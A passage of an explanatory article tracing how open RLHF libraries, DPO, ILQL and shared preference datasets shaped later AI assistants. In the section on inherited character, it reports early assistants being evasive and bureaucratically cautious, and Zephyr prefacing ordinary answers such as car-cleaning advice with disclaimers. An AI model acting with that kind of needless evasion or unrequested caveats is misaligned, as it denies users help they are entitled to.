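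Imitation has also returned as on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes text and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Lambert now covers the method alongside RLHF in his book, and von Werra and colleagues have made it one of TRL's stable methods. Alpaca and Vicuna, by contrast, learned from finished answers written by OpenAI's models. The teacher's feedback on the student's own text resembles the rounds of human editing that Schulman had suggested.

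Much less is public about the leading commercial models. On a podcast in 2024, Castricato said he did not know whether OpenAI still used PPO. Lambert guessed that companies like Google had around 10 million preference comparisons, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 training samples in typical open projects.

### Did the early libraries shape later assistants?

TRL began as one developer's project for GPT-2. Hugging Face released version 1.0 in March 2026 with a comparison of open training libraries, in which TRL had the most downloads. The library offers more than 75 training methods. PPO is still available, but it isn't on the announcement's list of stable trainers, which includes DPO and GRPO.

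| Library | Downloads a month | GitHub stars | Preference training | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3 million | 17,800 | DPO and many variants | Several machines, with limits on how it splits a model |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 | DPO | Large clusters |
| verl | 101,600 | 20,200 | None | Tested with 671 billion parameters |

Download counts overstate TRL's lead as a way to train large models, because other popular tools install it automatically and a beginner's experiment on one GPU counts as much as a company's training run. verl, which came from ByteDance's cloud business, has more GitHub stars and handles much larger models. The verl project reports that in December 2025 a group called Mind Lab used it with GRPO and small add-on matrices to train a trillion-parameter model on 64 GPUs.

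Castricato said on Interconnects that if ILQL, the offline method in trlX, had come out a week after ChatGPT, it "would have been the DPO that everyone uses". He thought ILQL had found users mainly because CarperAI built it into trlX, and that developers would have built their tools around it if it had received as much attention as DPO.

ILQL and DPO do have a similar core. ILQL multiplies each token's original probability by an exponential of its estimated benefit, and DPO's ideal policy does the same for whole outputs. But the timing counts against Castricato's claim. trlX already included ILQL when ChatGPT launched, and he recalls that the library's GitHub stars "exploded" afterwards. Newcomers could have chosen ILQL, but the best-known open chatbots of early 2023 used imitation instead.

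Castricato concedes that ILQL was less simple than DPO and had some stability problems. ILQL also adjusts probabilities as the model generates text, so it needs its own generation code, while DPO produces an ordinary language model that standard software can run. Better timing would probably have brought ILQL more users, but these problems would have remained.

There is better evidence that the libraries influenced open models. Rafailov and colleagues used CarperAI's summarization model as the starting point for both DPO and PPO. Seven of TRL's nine credited authors worked on Zephyr, which helped make DPO popular. Meta's list of preference data for Llama 2-Chat includes 33,139 synthetic comparisons, about 1% of the total, credited to Havrilla, one of trlX's main developers.

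The libraries could have had little influence on ChatGPT or the first Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic had built their own RLHF systems before public code could train large models with PPO. Later libraries have had more influence. The verl project lists ByteDance and Alibaba's Qwen team among its users and contributors. It names DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner as inspirations for its design, but not trlX or TRL.

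### The inherited character

Anthropic's phrase "helpful, honest, and harmless" spread well beyond the company. The Hugging Face team that built Zephyr called itself H4, for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy", but left harmlessness for future work. Meta used two of the three ideas, training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

Some people also noticed that assistants from different companies had similar personalities. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a tweet he thought about while working in a junior job at the company between October 2022 and May 2023. It asked why Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their assistants the character of "a traumatized bureaucrat", out of all the characters in literature. Vendrov thought it was because corporate customers and governments want cautious, hard-working bureaucrats. When he phoned the man who wrote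 the tweet, the man said instead that developers see a model do something weird, call it bad and make sure it never does it again.

Vendrov warns that he wrote little down at the time and is reconstructing conversations from memory. His explanation has some backing, though, because he recalls that Anthropic was pursuing uses such as automated customer support, and OpenAI had told InstructGPT's labelers to think of a customer assistant in borderline cases.

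But the timing fits the training explanation better. The RLHF models Anthropic described in April 2022, almost a year before it formally introduced Claude, were already evasive, and its researchers attributed this to the harmlessness training. Companies may have kept a cautious character because customers wanted it, but training could produce that character without customer demand. The two companies also shared a method and several of the people who had developed it, so similar results are not surprising.

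The evidence of inheritance is more direct for models whose developers describe their data. Zephyr's first version often began its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The phrases came from the GPT-3.5 dialogues it had trained on. Tunstall and colleagues filtered these dialogues, partly to remove such responses, and kept about 200,000 of the 1.47 million.

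Early work also reached later assistants through preference data. Meta collected 43,966 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and trained its safety reward model on all of them, along with its own data. The model may therefore have learned from the nonsensical and harmful replies that Anthropic's data marks as preferred. Meta kept the public datasets because it saw no sign that they did harm and thought they might make its reward models harder to exploit. It did not report how Llama 2-Chat would have behaved without them.

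Some early data was still in use years later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the list of post-training data for Olmo 3, which includes 7,132 Open Assistant examples for supervised fine-tuning and 493 for DPO, about 0.3% of the examples in each stage. WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, accounts for about 14% of the supervised examples. These figures don't measure how much each source affected the finished model.

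That effect is hard to measure even with full access to the data. Castricato said on Interconnects that he had trained several models on the same preference dataset, removing a different random 10% each time. He could see that the models behaved differently, but he found the differences extremely hard to measure and had almost no way to tell which missing examples had caused them.
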